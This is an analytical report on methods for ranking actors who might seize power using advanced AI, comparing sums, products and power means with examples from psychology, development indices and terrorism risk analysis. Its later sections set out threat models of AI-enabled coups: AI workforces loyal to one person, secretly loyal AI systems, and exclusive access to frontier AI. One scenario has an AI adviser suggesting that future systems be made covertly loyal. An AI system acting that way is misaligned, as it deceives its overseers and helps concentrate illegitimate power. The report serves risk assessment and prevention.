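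The best argument for adding comes from psychology. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) reviewed studies in which people used a set of scores to predict, for example, students' grades or psychiatric diagnoses. Earlier work had shown that a weighted sum fitted to past cases predicts better than human judges. Dawes found that the exact weights hardly matter, as long as each factor counts in the right direction. Sums with equal weights also beat the judges, and sums with random weights did at least as well as the judges on average. The table gives the correlation between each kind of prediction and the true answer.

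| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

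Dawes's explanation is that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining it. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the features they saw, and rated how severe each case was overall. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the features the same doctors had coded did. Fischhoff's volunteers had the same trouble combining information about their spinners.

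Equal weights are also sensible when there are no past cases to learn from. Dawes reports that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per factor before they do better than equal ones. With three factors, that would require 45 to 60 past attempts to seize power with AI, with the actor in each scored on all three.

A plain sum approximates the rule in the last row of the table better than it approximates a full product. The experimenters valued each ellipse by its size, shape and greyness, using the formula ij + jk + ik. Although every term is a product, a plain sum correlated with this rule at 0.97. The rule has no veto, because if i is zero, jk remains, and an ellipse needs two zeros before its value disappears. The rule for a seizure of power that needs all three factors is ijk. For three independent scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, a plain sum correlates at 0.96 with the ellipse rule and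 at 0.85 with the full product. A correlation of 0.85 is still high, but it describes the whole list, and the disagreements fall mainly on lopsided actors, such as a very powerful one with little motive.

Dawes's result also depends on the factors not being negatively correlated. If X and Y are unrelated, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, so it matters little which one is used. If X and Y correlate at −0.5, the two sums correlate at only 0.5, and the choice of weights matters a lot. Means and motive could be negatively correlated, because people who already hold great power may have less to gain from a coup than outsiders do, although having means can also increase ambition.

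Averaging is easier to justify within a single factor. Teorell, Coppedge and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Electoral Democracy with V-Dem Data*, distinguish symptoms of a trait from the parts that make it up. Symptoms are usually averaged because one can partly substitute for another, as with ballot fraud and the intimidation of opposition candidates, which are both symptoms of unclean elections. When each part is necessary, multiplying the scores or taking the lowest is more appropriate. A leader's attacks on the courts, purges of critics and talk of staying past the end of a term are noisy signs of one motive. Averaging them dilutes an expert's error about any one sign, while multiplying them would let one missing sign cancel the rest.

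People who keep warning lists have another reason to add the scores. Suppose an actor scores 0.9 for both means and opportunity, and analysts can't agree whether motive is 0.05 or 0.5. The product is either 0.04 or 0.41, which could put the actor at the bottom of the list or the top. The average is either 0.62 or 0.77, so the actor stays high enough to be noticed. Guru and colleagues had a similar worry when they chose to add scores for banned accounts. If missing someone is much worse than an unnecessary look, this stability is worth having, but the total no longer estimates the chance of a seizure.

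### Judging capabilities, not intentions

One tradition in military intelligence in effect removes motive from the ranking, because officers list what an enemy can do and leave out guesses about what it will do. Smith gives two reasons for this in *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, an article in the second issue of the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. The first is that predicting what a country will do takes luck and "divination" as well as knowledge, whereas people can learn to work out what it can do and get better at it. The second is that ruling out a possibility, even after careful thought, can lead to disaster. Some officers even held that a commander must prepare for every enemy capability as if the enemy were certain to use it.

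Applying this doctrine means giving motive a weight of zero in a sum, or giving everyone a motive score of 1 in a product.

Smith calls the strictest version "somewhat academic" and doubts that any good commander ever followed it, because countries are capable of far too many things. Britain could conquer Iceland, and American security would suffer if it did, but analysts leave this out because it would serve no British aim that they know of. They also leave out actions that a country's politics or morals seem to rule out, and those that would require too great a sacrifice.

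Smith wants analysts to do this cautiously, because few people would have predicted that Tito would turn against Stalin or that Germans would support Hitler. The safer course is "rejecting many as improbable but none as impossible". Because the subject was so important, estimates on the Soviet Union always mentioned its ability to fight a general war with the United States, even though analysts thought a deliberate war highly improbable.

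Smith also distinguishes gross capabilities, meaning what a force could do if nobody resisted, from net capabilities, which allow for resistance. If both sides grow stronger in the same proportion, their gross capabilities rise but their net capabilities stay the same. Ranking AI companies by computing power ranks them by gross capability. An analyst judging net capability has to estimate what a company could do while rival labs, the police and the army tried to stop it, so the estimate includes part of opportunity.

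The doctrine works best for ranking offices over a long period, because the holders will change but most of the means will stay. It also suits the design of safeguards, since a limit on what any chief executive can do works whether or not the current one is ambitious. It is much less useful for ranking people, because it always puts the strongest actor first and can't distinguish between two lab leaders with similar companies when only one of them wants to rule.

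### The powerless fanatic

The typical error in adding the factors is to rank a fanatic with no resources above a capable actor with a moderate motive. In the invented example below, the scores are the conditional probabilities from the chain rule, so their product is the chance of a seizure.

| Actor | Means | Motive | Opportunity | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanatic | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.62 | 0.012 |
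| Reluctant giant | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.60 | 0 |
| Capable actor | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.105 |

Adding the factors ranks the capable actor last, even though that actor is almost nine times as likely as the fanatic to seize power and the giant will never try.

No set of positive weights can put the capable actor ahead of both the fanatic and the giant. It outscores the giant only if motive weighs more than means, and the fanatic only if the reverse is true. If means gets a weight of 1.2, for example, the capable actor moves just ahead of the fanatic, at 1.64 to 1.62, but the giant rises to 1.80.

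### The power mean

The power mean is a family of rules that includes both extremes and everything between them:

M = (w₁x₁^ρ + w₂x₂^ρ + w₃x₃^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The x's are the three scores, the weights w add up to 1, and ρ (rho) controls how much a high score can make up for a low one. The analyst raises each score to the power ρ, takes the weighted average, and then raises the result to the power 1/ρ.

When ρ is 1, the powers change nothing and M is the ordinary weighted average, which ranks actors exactly as the weighted sum does. When ρ is 0 the formula has no value, because it requires dividing by zero, but as ρ gets close to 0, M gets close to the geometric mean. With equal weights and three factors, the geometric mean is the cube root of the product, so it gives the same order as multiplying. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, M approaches the lowest score:

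M = min(means, motive, opportunity)

The scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 show how much this matters. For ρ = −1, the powers are 1/0.9, 1/0.9 and 1/0.05, or about 1.11, 1.11 and 20. Their average is 7.41, so the combined score is 1/7.41, or 0.135. The table gives the results for other values of ρ, with equal weights. The last column compares the effect of a tiny gain in the low score with that of an equal gain in one of the high scores.

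| ρ | Name of the rule | M | Worth of a gain in the low score, relative to a high one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 0.617 | 1 |
| 0.5 | | 0.500 | 4.2 |
| Near 0 | Geometric mean | 0.343 | 18 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.135 | 324 |
| Towards −∞ | Minimum | 0.05 | Only the low score counts |

The figures in the last column come from (0.9/0.05)^(1−ρ), or 18^(1−ρ). In a sum, the rate of exchange between factors is fixed. For any ρ below 1, a factor becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer, and its value rises faster the lower ρ is.

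An actor with 0.4 on all three factors gets an M of 0.4 whatever ρ is. The lopsided actor therefore ranks above it with the arithmetic mean and below it with the geometric mean, and the ranking reverses at a ρ of about 0.18.

A score of zero brings M down to zero only if ρ is zero or negative. At ρ = 0.5, an actor with 0.9, 0.9 and 0 still gets 0.40. This mild setting still corrects the order in the fanatic example, where the capable actor gets 0.49, the fanatic 0.41 and the giant 0.35. An analyst can therefore fix the worst failure of adding without letting a zero on any one factor reduce M to zero.

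The minimum has a different drawback, which is that the lowest score alone determines the result. An actor who scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 ties with one who scores 0.05 on everything, so the rule discards the information about the other two factors. This led Teorell and colleagues to prefer multiplication when every component is necessary.

### Screening before adding

A simpler compromise is to remove every actor that falls below a minimum on any factor, then rank the rest by their sums. With a minimum of 0.1, the fanatic fails on means, the giant fails on motive, and the capable actor remains. The rule is easy to explain, and the first step needs only a yes or no on each factor. Dawes describes universities that instead use a sum first, to screen applicants, and then human judgement to choose among those who pass.

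With a cut-off, a small difference in one factor can decide whether an actor is excluded. An actor with 0.9, 0.09 and 0.9 is excluded, while one with 0.11 on everything stays in. If these are conditional probabilities, the excluded actor is about 55 times as likely to seize power. Above the cut-off, the sum still lets high scores make up for a low one. An actor with 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 ranks above one with 0.6 on everything, by 1.9 to 1.8, although its product is less than half as large.

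An analyst can make a strict cutoff less risky by screening on the highest plausible score instead of the best guess. An actor whose motive score is probably 0.02 but could be 0.4 would then pass. Smith's advice about the improbable and the impossible also suggests keeping excluded actors on a second list and reviewing it when circumstances change.

### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) faced the same choice with its Human Development Index, which combines countries' scores for health, education and income. Until 2010 it took the arithmetic mean of the three. It then switched to the geometric mean, which a background paper, *Improving the Measurement of Human Development* (Herrero, Martínez and Villar, 2010), had proposed. The switch makes little difference for countries with fairly even scores. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes*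 (2025) give Benin 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. The geometric mean of these scores is 0.515, and the arithmetic mean is 0.525.

UNDP's main reason for dropping the arithmetic mean was that it treats the three dimensions as perfect substitutes. Rodríguez, then head of research at the UNDP office that produces the index, defended the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. Rodríguez argues that if an HIV epidemic strikes a country, improving health should become more urgent, but under the old formula it would count for exactly as much as before.

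UNDP also wanted changes in any dimension to be noticed. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, replies that multiplying can hide changes. A country that scores 0.5 on health and 0.4 and 0 on the other two dimensions has a geometric mean of 0. If its health score rises to 0.8, the geometric mean is still 0, while the arithmetic mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4. The same thing could happen on a list of people who might seize power. If a general with a motive score of zero gains control of a leading AI system, the product stays at zero, and anyone who looks only at the overall scores will miss the change.

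Martin Ravallion, then a research director at the World Bank, criticized the trade-offs in the new formula. He calculated that, under it, an extra 51 cents of income per person would make up for losing one year of life expectancy in Zimbabwe, while in Qatar it would take $8,800 (Ravallion 2010, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*). Anand cites a later calculation by Ravallion that Zimbabwe, with no change in income or schooling, would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to match the next-lowest country. Anand thinks an extra year of life should count the same everywhere and recommends going back to the arithmetic mean.

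*The First Law of Development Stats* (2010), a post from New York University's Development Research Institute, criticized the new method for making Africa look worse. Rodríguez answered that the effect was small, since Africa's average score was 62.3% of the world's under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

The moral objection doesn't apply to a ranking of threats. Valuing a year of life less because the person is poor seems unjust, but it isn't unjust to give an extra battalion less weight when its general doesn't want to rule.

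Zimbabwe's position also had a technical cause, which does apply to ranking actors. Its income per person was $176, and UNDP had set the bottom of the scale at $163, so its income score was only about 0.01. Setting the bottom at $100 would have made that score about seven times as high. The choice of minimum therefore matters even for actors who score above zero, because an actor just above the minimum will rank very low almost regardless of its other scores.

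Ravallion agrees that perfect substitution was a flaw, but prefers an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty that builds diminishing returns into each score and then adds the results. To rank actors this way, one could add the square roots of their three scores, which gives the same order as the power mean with ρ = 0.5. The analyst can still say what share of the total came from each factor, an advantage of sums that Anand stresses.

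UNDP still uses the geometric mean across the three dimensions, but within education it takes the arithmetic mean of adults' years of schooling and children's expected years of schooling. It lets one make up fully for the other because many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are eager to get every child into school. So UNDP averages within a factor and multiplies across factors, much as the distinction between symptoms and necessary parts would suggest.

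### V-Dem's half-and-half rule

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project with its headquarters at the University of Gothenburg, adds and multiplies in the same index. Its measure of electoral democracy has five components: elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association, suffrage and freedom of expression. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, give a formula that amounts to

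index = ½ × (product of the five) + ½ × (weighted average of the five)

Elected officials and suffrage each get half the weight of the other components in the average, because a regime can satisfy them on paper.

Coppedge and colleagues give the product and the average equal weight because they accept the arguments for both and have no strong reason to prefer either. They multiply because universal suffrage means little if the government rigs the elections, and they average because freedoms still count when the right to vote is limited. Before 1971, for example, Switzerland restricted the suffrage, but people without a vote could still protest, join associations and read independent media, which made it less undemocratic than Italy under Mussolini.

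Teorell and colleagues add the practical reason that each half of the formula separates countries that the other scores similarly. Countries with a product of zero can have averages as high as 0.77, so the average distinguishes between them. The product also separates countries with high averages, since it ranges from 0.18 to 0.94 for those with an average above 0.80.

The even split is easy to criticise because it was chosen for lack of a reason to prefer any other. Coppedge and colleagues can partly answer that the choice hardly matters, since the official index correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with several alternatives, including a pure sum and a pure product. But they attribute this to strong correlations among most of the components. An analyst can't assume that means, motive and opportunity are as closely correlated, and the hard cases are actors like the fanatic and the giant, who score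 high on one factor and low on another.

With equal weights in the average, V-Dem's rule gives the capable actor 0.30, the fanatic 0.28 and the giant 0.27. It correctly ranks the capable actor above the fanatic, but only narrowly, because products of fractions tend to be small and most of the score therefore comes from the average. Like the sum, the rule ranks the actor with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 above the one with 0.4 on every factor, giving them 0.33 and 0.23.

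V-Dem (2026) also lists the additive and multiplicative indices separately, and analysts who rank actors could do the same. A high sum with a low product is a sign that an actor's rank depends on one weak factor, which is probably the one to investigate next.

V-Dem's indices for other kinds of democracy use something like a softer screen. Before combining the electoral score with another score, such as the one for public deliberation, the project raises the electoral score to the power 1.585. A score of 0.5 then counts as 0.33 and a score of 0.2 as 0.08, while a score of 1 stays at 1. An analyst could treat motive the same way, so that low scores lose most of their influence without a cut-off.

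### Questions for choosing ρ

If an analyst has estimated the conditional probabilities in the chain rule and wants to rank actors by their chance of seizing power, only multiplying those probabilities gives the correct order. This corresponds to a ρ of zero with equal weights. The analyst can reasonably consider other rules when the scores are rough ratings, or when the ranking is used to decide who gets attention.

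In those cases, the analyst can find ρ by comparing invented actors who all have the same opportunity, after first using such comparisons to find the weights. If an actor with 0.8 for means and 0.2 for motive deserves as much attention as one with those scores reversed, the two factors have equal weight.

The analyst then compares the first of these actors with someone who has the same score on both factors, and asks how high that score must be for the two actors to deserve equal attention. Opportunity adds the same amount to each actor's total, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

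| Even score that matches 0.8 and 0.2 | ρ |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 0.40 | Near 0 |
| 0.32 | −1 |
| 0.20 | Towards −∞ |

Repeating the question with 0.4 and 0.1 tests whether a single ρ fits a person's answers. Both scores are half what they were, so under any power mean the matching score should halve too. Someone who answers 0.40 the first time and 0.25 the second is multiplying among strong actors and averaging among weak ones, which no single ρ can represent.

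Analysts also need to answer a separate question about zeros, which is whether an actor with no motive should move up the list if its means double. Anyone who says yes needs a ρ above zero. An analyst who says yes but gave 0.40 as the matching score probably wants the ranking both to estimate who will seize power and to identify who has become able to. Two separate lists would do this better than a compromise value of ρ.

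## When means strengthen motive or create opportunity

Every rule so far assumes that changing one score doesn't change the others, so doubling an actor's means leaves its motive score unchanged. But greater means may strengthen motive. A minister who would never join a coup with a one in ten chance of success might consider it at nine in ten. If greater means raise both motive and opportunity, that is a much better argument that overwhelming means can make up for a weak motive than the fact that a high score can offset a low one in a sum.

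### A threshold for trying

Suppose an actor gains B if an attempt to seize power succeeds and loses C if it fails, counting both relative to doing nothing. If the chance of success is p, the attempt is worth pB − (1−p)C on average. An actor who cares only about this average will try when it is above zero, which happens when

p > C/(B+C)

With B = 1 and C = 9, failure would be nine times as bad for the actor as success would be good, and the threshold is 0.9. Greater means raise p, and they may also reduce C. For example, a president whose security forces would stay loyal after a failed attempt has less reason to fear prison. If C falls to 1, the threshold drops to 0.5. An actor with a 0.6 chance of success would then make an attempt it would not have made before, even though its desire for power has not changed.

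If B is zero or negative, no value of p is high enough, because even certain success would bring the actor nothing it wants. Greater means can lead an actor with a weak wish for power to attempt to seize it, but not an actor with no such wish, so the reluctant giant from the last section still scores zero.

For everyone else, means count twice because they affect both whether the actor tries and whether the attempt works. Suppose that B is 1. Analysts rarely know C, so suppose also that it is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 9. The actor tries if C is below p/(1−p).

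| Chance of success, p | Chance of an attempt | Chance of a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of a seizure becomes more than six times as high. An analyst who updated the means score but left motive at 0.11 would get 0.09 instead of 0.36. The mistake is to score motive from personality alone and never revisit it. Multiplication is still valid, because the motive term in the chain rule is the probability of an attempt given the means the actor really has.

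Means can also weaken motive by giving people more to lose. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the interviewer, Daniel Filan, remarked that the heads of AI labs seem to have fairly comfortable lives. If a company's growth raises its chief executive's C from 9 to 19, the threshold rises to 0.95. But the prize may grow too. Forethought expects that a ruler with advanced AI could replace even close allies and perhaps stay in power indefinitely, so the winner would not have to share much with anyone.

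One actor's means can strengthen someone else's motive. Forethought's list of possible reasons for seizing power includes the belief that holding back would lead to a catastrophe. Since B and C are measured relative to doing nothing, a worse outcome from doing nothing raises B and lowers C by the same amount. Suppose an actor with B = 1 and C = 9 comes to believe that a rival will otherwise take over, and that this would leave it 4 worse off. B and C are then both 5, so the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The same fear could lead someone who would dislike ruling to seize power.

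### Scruples, loyalty and error

The model treats a coup as a bet, but many people would refuse to attempt one at any odds. Davidson told AXRP that company leaders will quite likely use AI to increase their own power a little, but that something egregious might be a step too far for them. An analyst could add a term, S, for the actor's moral aversion to the attempt, which counts against it whether or not it works. The threshold then becomes (C+S)/(B+C). With B = 1 and C = 9, an S of 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95, and an S of 1 or more rules out an attempt. This still assumes that the actor weighs scruples against gains, which a general loyal to the constitution may never do.

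An actor decides whether to try to seize power based on its estimate of p, the probability of success, and that estimate can be wrong. Someone who thinks p is 0.95 when it is really 0.2 will probably try and fail. If new means increase an actor's confidence more than its real chance of success, there will be more attempts but not necessarily more seizures.

Filan suggested that a company might also hold back because, if it had managed to build AI with concealed aims, it ought to worry that the AI was deceiving the company too. Davidson was not convinced, since the company might have strong evidence that its system was safe, but he agreed that a company already worried about this would hesitate to deploy the system widely enough for a coup.

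Plotters may also never make a single decision to seize power. Forethought thinks the most plausible plotters start out seeking much more moderate amounts of power. Each step then has its own small B and C, and a person could gain a lot of power without ever weighing up a coup.

Timing also links the factors. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who strikes only on a day when the chance of success reaches a level the attacker has chosen. A patient attacker sets the level high, waits longer and is more likely to succeed when it strikes. So an attempt's chance of success depends on the attacker's decision rule as well as its strength.

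The same applies to coups. Suppose the chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across openings. An actor who attempts a coup only when that chance is at least 90% uses one opening in ten and succeeds 95% of the time, which gives a 9.5% chance of a seizure per opening. An analyst who multiplied the 10% chance of an attempt by the 50% average chance of success across all openings would get only 5%. This method underestimates cautious actors because they act only when they are likely to succeed.

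### Three ways AI could link the factors

Forethought describes three mechanisms through which advanced AI could make coups easier. Each of them changes more than one factor.

If an AI workforce loyal to a single leader replaced officials and soldiers, it would increase the leader's means by providing staff and armed force without the need to persuade anyone. It would also increase opportunity, because the people who might have refused illegal orders would no longer be in their posts. Counting both effects isn't double counting, because gaining a loyal force is a separate advantage from removing people who could refuse.

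Heads of state and senior military officials benefit most from this mechanism, although a chief executive could do something similar inside a company. The mechanism may also lower C. Davidson points out that a president can push for loyal AI openly and give legitimate reasons for it, and so runs little risk of getting caught. A leader might want obedient systems simply to get things done, so the means could be in place before any motive to seize power exists.

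AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. This would give more means to someone with no formal command over the army or the civil service. Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI project the most likely beneficiary, but a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state could also be responsible. Hidden loyalties would also increase opportunity, because overseers can't respond to loyalties they don't know about.

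The effect on motive is less clear. A better test might expose a hidden loyalty years later, so C stays high, whereas it doesn't for a president acting openly. Davidson also thinks it may be hard to predict whether the plan would work, because armed forces use many specialised systems, have serious security practices, and already look for foreign interference. An executive facing such uncertain odds may never reach the threshold.

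The remaining mechanism is exclusive access to the most capable AI. It increases the holder's means, and also their opportunity, because courts, rivals and auditors have no comparable AI to help them notice or resist what the holder does. AI companies have exclusive access to their own systems by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene heavily in AI development to get it. Within a company, access could narrow to a few executives as AI takes over the researchers' work.

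Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that software improvements alone will produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. If that happens, a company four months ahead of its competitors might have a very large advantage.

These mechanisms strengthen one another. Forethought illustrates this with a fictional scenario in which the US government puts one man in charge of a national AI project. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Later he begins to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, and his AI adviser, which nobody else can use, suggests making future systems secretly loyal to him. He develops a motive last, partly because of what he has built. An analyst who scored him when he was appointed would have rated his means high and his motive very low.

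Greater means can also reduce opportunity. Forethought expects that governments may become more worried about AI as it gets more powerful, and may merge the private labs into a single project. A chief executive could therefore lose control of a company because of its success.

### When means change hands

The means of an actor who doesn't want to seize power can pass to one who does. Forethought expects more attempts to steal leading AI models as the models improve, and thinks it likely that major foreign adversaries will have insiders in each other's top projects. A head of state could also demand access to a company's systems on national security grounds, and Davidson thinks the companies might be in a weak position to negotiate. Successors inherit means as well. A president who fills the government with personally loyal AI, with no thought of a coup, sets a precedent for later presidents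 who may be less restrained.

In the last section's example, the fanatic had means of 0.02, a motive of 1 and an opportunity of 0.6, so the chance of a seizure was 0.012. Suppose the fanatic has a 10% chance of stealing the reluctant giant's AI, which would raise the fanatic's means to 1. The chance of a seizure becomes

0.9 × 0.012 + 0.1 × (1 × 1 × 0.6) = 0.071

or almost six times what it was. This is probably too high, because a thief who copies a model leaves the original behind, and the giant could use it to fight back. If resistance held the fanatic's means to 0.5, the total would still be 0.041.

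The giant's own score is correctly zero in a list of people who might seize power, because the extra risk comes from the fanatic. But an analyst who stopped watching the giant for that reason would overlook where better security would help most. A leader who is unwilling to seize power also has a reason to support limits on the office while still holding it. Forethought compares this with George Washington and most later presidents, who chose not to seek a third term.

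### Averages that hide a connection

Entering an average for an uncertain score goes wrong when the doubt is connected to the other factors. A standard result in probability gives the size of the error:

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X,Y)

E[X] is the expected value of X, its average weighted by probability. Cov(X,Y) is the covariance of X and Y, which is positive if they tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.

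Take two factors, each equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. Both have an average of 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25.

| How the factors are related | Covariance | Expected product |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always high or low together | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| One high whenever the other is low | −0.16 | 0.09 |

Two actors with the same average scores can therefore differ by a factor of more than four, and the ranking can also change. An actor who scores a steady 0.4 on both factors has a product of 0.16. Multiplying averages ranks this actor below one whose factors each average 0.5, but the steady actor should rank higher if the other actor's factors move in opposite directions.

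In the threshold model, a better chance of success makes an attempt more likely, which is one reason to expect a positive covariance. Another is that crises could increase means and opportunity together. Forethought warns that war could lead to rushed military deployments of AI, and that emergency powers could let a head of state bring in AI systems with minimal oversight. The covariance could be negative where visible strength attracts regulators, or where powerful people have the most to lose.

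An analyst can avoid estimating covariances by scoring and multiplying all three factors within each scenario, then averaging the results across scenarios. Here is an invented example for a head of government, with a 20% chance of a crisis.

| Scenario | Probability | Means | Motive | Opportunity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Crisis | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

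The weighted average of the two products is 0.0196. If the analyst instead averages each factor first, the averages are 0.28, 0.14 and 0.18, and their product is 0.007, a little over a third of the correct figure. Averaging each factor separately hides the fact that nearly all the risk comes from the crisis.

### The dispute over the terrorism formula

Terrorism analysts have argued about this problem for years, because many of them use the same formula as *Converging Risks*: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes multiplying the three as a widely used approach. Threat is usually the probability of an attack, and vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it happens, so the product is the expected harm.

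Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the formula does not adjust for correlations among its parts. He also argued that analysts should model how intelligent opponents pursue their goals, instead of guessing directly how likely they are to take each action. He recommended models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence accordingly.

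In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defend the use of probabilities and call expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator" of risk. They agree that attackers adapt, but argue that analysts can estimate probabilities given today's defences and reassess them when the defences change. They also say experts find it easier to judge which of two attacks is likelier than to give either one an absolute probability, which is encouraging if only a ranking is needed.

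Their best argument for using numbers is that people can take the same words to mean very different odds. In 1951, American intelligence described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility". Readers in the State Department took this to mean odds much lower than the 65% that Sherman Kent, of the Board of National Estimates, had in mind. When Kent asked the colleagues who had helped write the estimate what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

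Brown and Cox replied with an invented record of past attacks. The defender sees only the first row of the table and can strengthen its defences against only one type of attack.

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

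Type B works better than type A for elite and ordinary attackers alike. Type A looks about four times as likely to succeed only because the elite have nearly always chosen it. A defender who sees that overall difference would naturally guard against A. If stronger defences against A push attackers towards B, each group will succeed about twice as often as before.

The example is sound, but it doesn't show that the multiplication is wrong. Of the 2,111 attacks on record, 24% were successful type A attacks and 5% were successful type B attacks, and multiplying threat by vulnerability gives exactly those figures. They would stay accurate as long as everyone kept behaving the same way, but they don't predict what will happen after the defender changes something, because the attackers then change too.

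A ranking of actors avoids part of this problem by scoring strong and weak actors separately. The scores could still be wrong if they are based on records of past coups. If the most capable plotters tended to choose one route to power, that route will look easier than it is, and an ordinary plotter who takes it will get too high a score.

Opponents may also know more than the analyst does. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can carry out only one of two attacks, with chances of success of 30% and 60%, and would normally choose the second. If the attacker can find out in advance whether each attack would work, and attacks only if at least one would, the chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%. Brown and Cox present this as an example of better information for attackers reducing the threat. But every attack now succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60%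 to 72%. For a seizure of power, which might be irreversible, the chance of a successful attack matters more than the chance of an attack. A leader with exclusive access to an excellent AI adviser would be in much the same position as this attacker.

The estimates can change behaviour. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who reads the defender's list of the five likeliest attacks and always picks the one in the middle, so the attacks at the top of the list have no chance of happening.

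Barry Ezell, one of the defenders, answered that intelligence analysts obviously take terrorists' knowledge into account, and that toy examples do not prove the alternative methods would work on real problems. The two critics, Brown and Cox, replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't account for knowledge they lack, and that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Their reply is logically correct, but it doesn't show how often correlations reverse real rankings.

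The US National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepts threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sensible way to break down risk. For terrorism, however, it concludes that their product is "not an adequate calculation tool", because the three are not usually independent and choices that affect one influence the others. Analysts could in principle estimate conditional probabilities and multiply those, but the committee thought the feedback between the three was too complicated to represent so simply. It did not raise this objection for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes, which don't adapt to defences, and it judged the department's models of them to be near the state of the art.

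The National Research Council committee also found that FEMA was not really using the product to distribute its grants. The agency had set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant, partly because it lacked the staff to assess them all. In most programmes it gave threat 20% of the weight and consequence 80%, and in some it cut threat to 10% so that the results depended less on assumptions about terrorists. Population dominated the consequence score, so the committee concluded that the formula roughly amounted to ranking places by population. It recommended that FEMA say so openly.

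The dispute gives anyone ranking possible coup-makers a reason to rescore the other actors when one actor's scores change. Suppose a government takes over the private AI labs to prevent a company from staging a coup. The chief executives lose most of their means, and if everyone else's scores stay fixed, the danger appears to have fallen. But the head of government now controls those systems, faces fewer rivals with comparable AI, and may be more willing to try. Davidson thinks a very carefully designed central project could still reduce the risk of a coup, because the companies currently face so few checks, but that several regulated projects would probably reduce it further.

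## What tests of the rules have found

Nobody can test the combination rules on AI-enabled seizures of power, because none are on record. Researchers have compared adding with multiplying in studies of how well people do their jobs and of whether states start disputes. The job studies mostly favour adding, while the conflict studies lean towards multiplying. Much of the disagreement probably comes from who is in the samples.

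### Ability and motivation at work

Management textbooks have long taught that performance is ability times motivation, so a brilliant employee who makes no effort achieves nothing. Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability*. They reviewed more than 3,000 studies and found 57 that measured ability, motivation and performance in suitable ways. None of the 57 reported the figures needed to tell a product from a sum, so the team asked the original researchers for their data. This gave them 55 samples with 11,283 people for the separate effects of ability and motivation, and 40 samples with 8,507 people for the test of the product.

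Their main method was moderated regression, which has two steps. The researcher first finds the weighted sum that best predicts performance:

performance = b₀ + b₁ × ability + b₂ × motivation

The researcher then adds a term for the product and fits the weights again:

performance = b₀ + b₁ × ability + b₂ × motivation + b₃ × (ability × motivation)

An extra point of ability adds the same amount to the predicted outcome for everyone if b₃ is zero, but adds more for highly motivated people if b₃ is positive. This difference is called an interaction, and the improvement in prediction from the first step to the second shows how much it matters.

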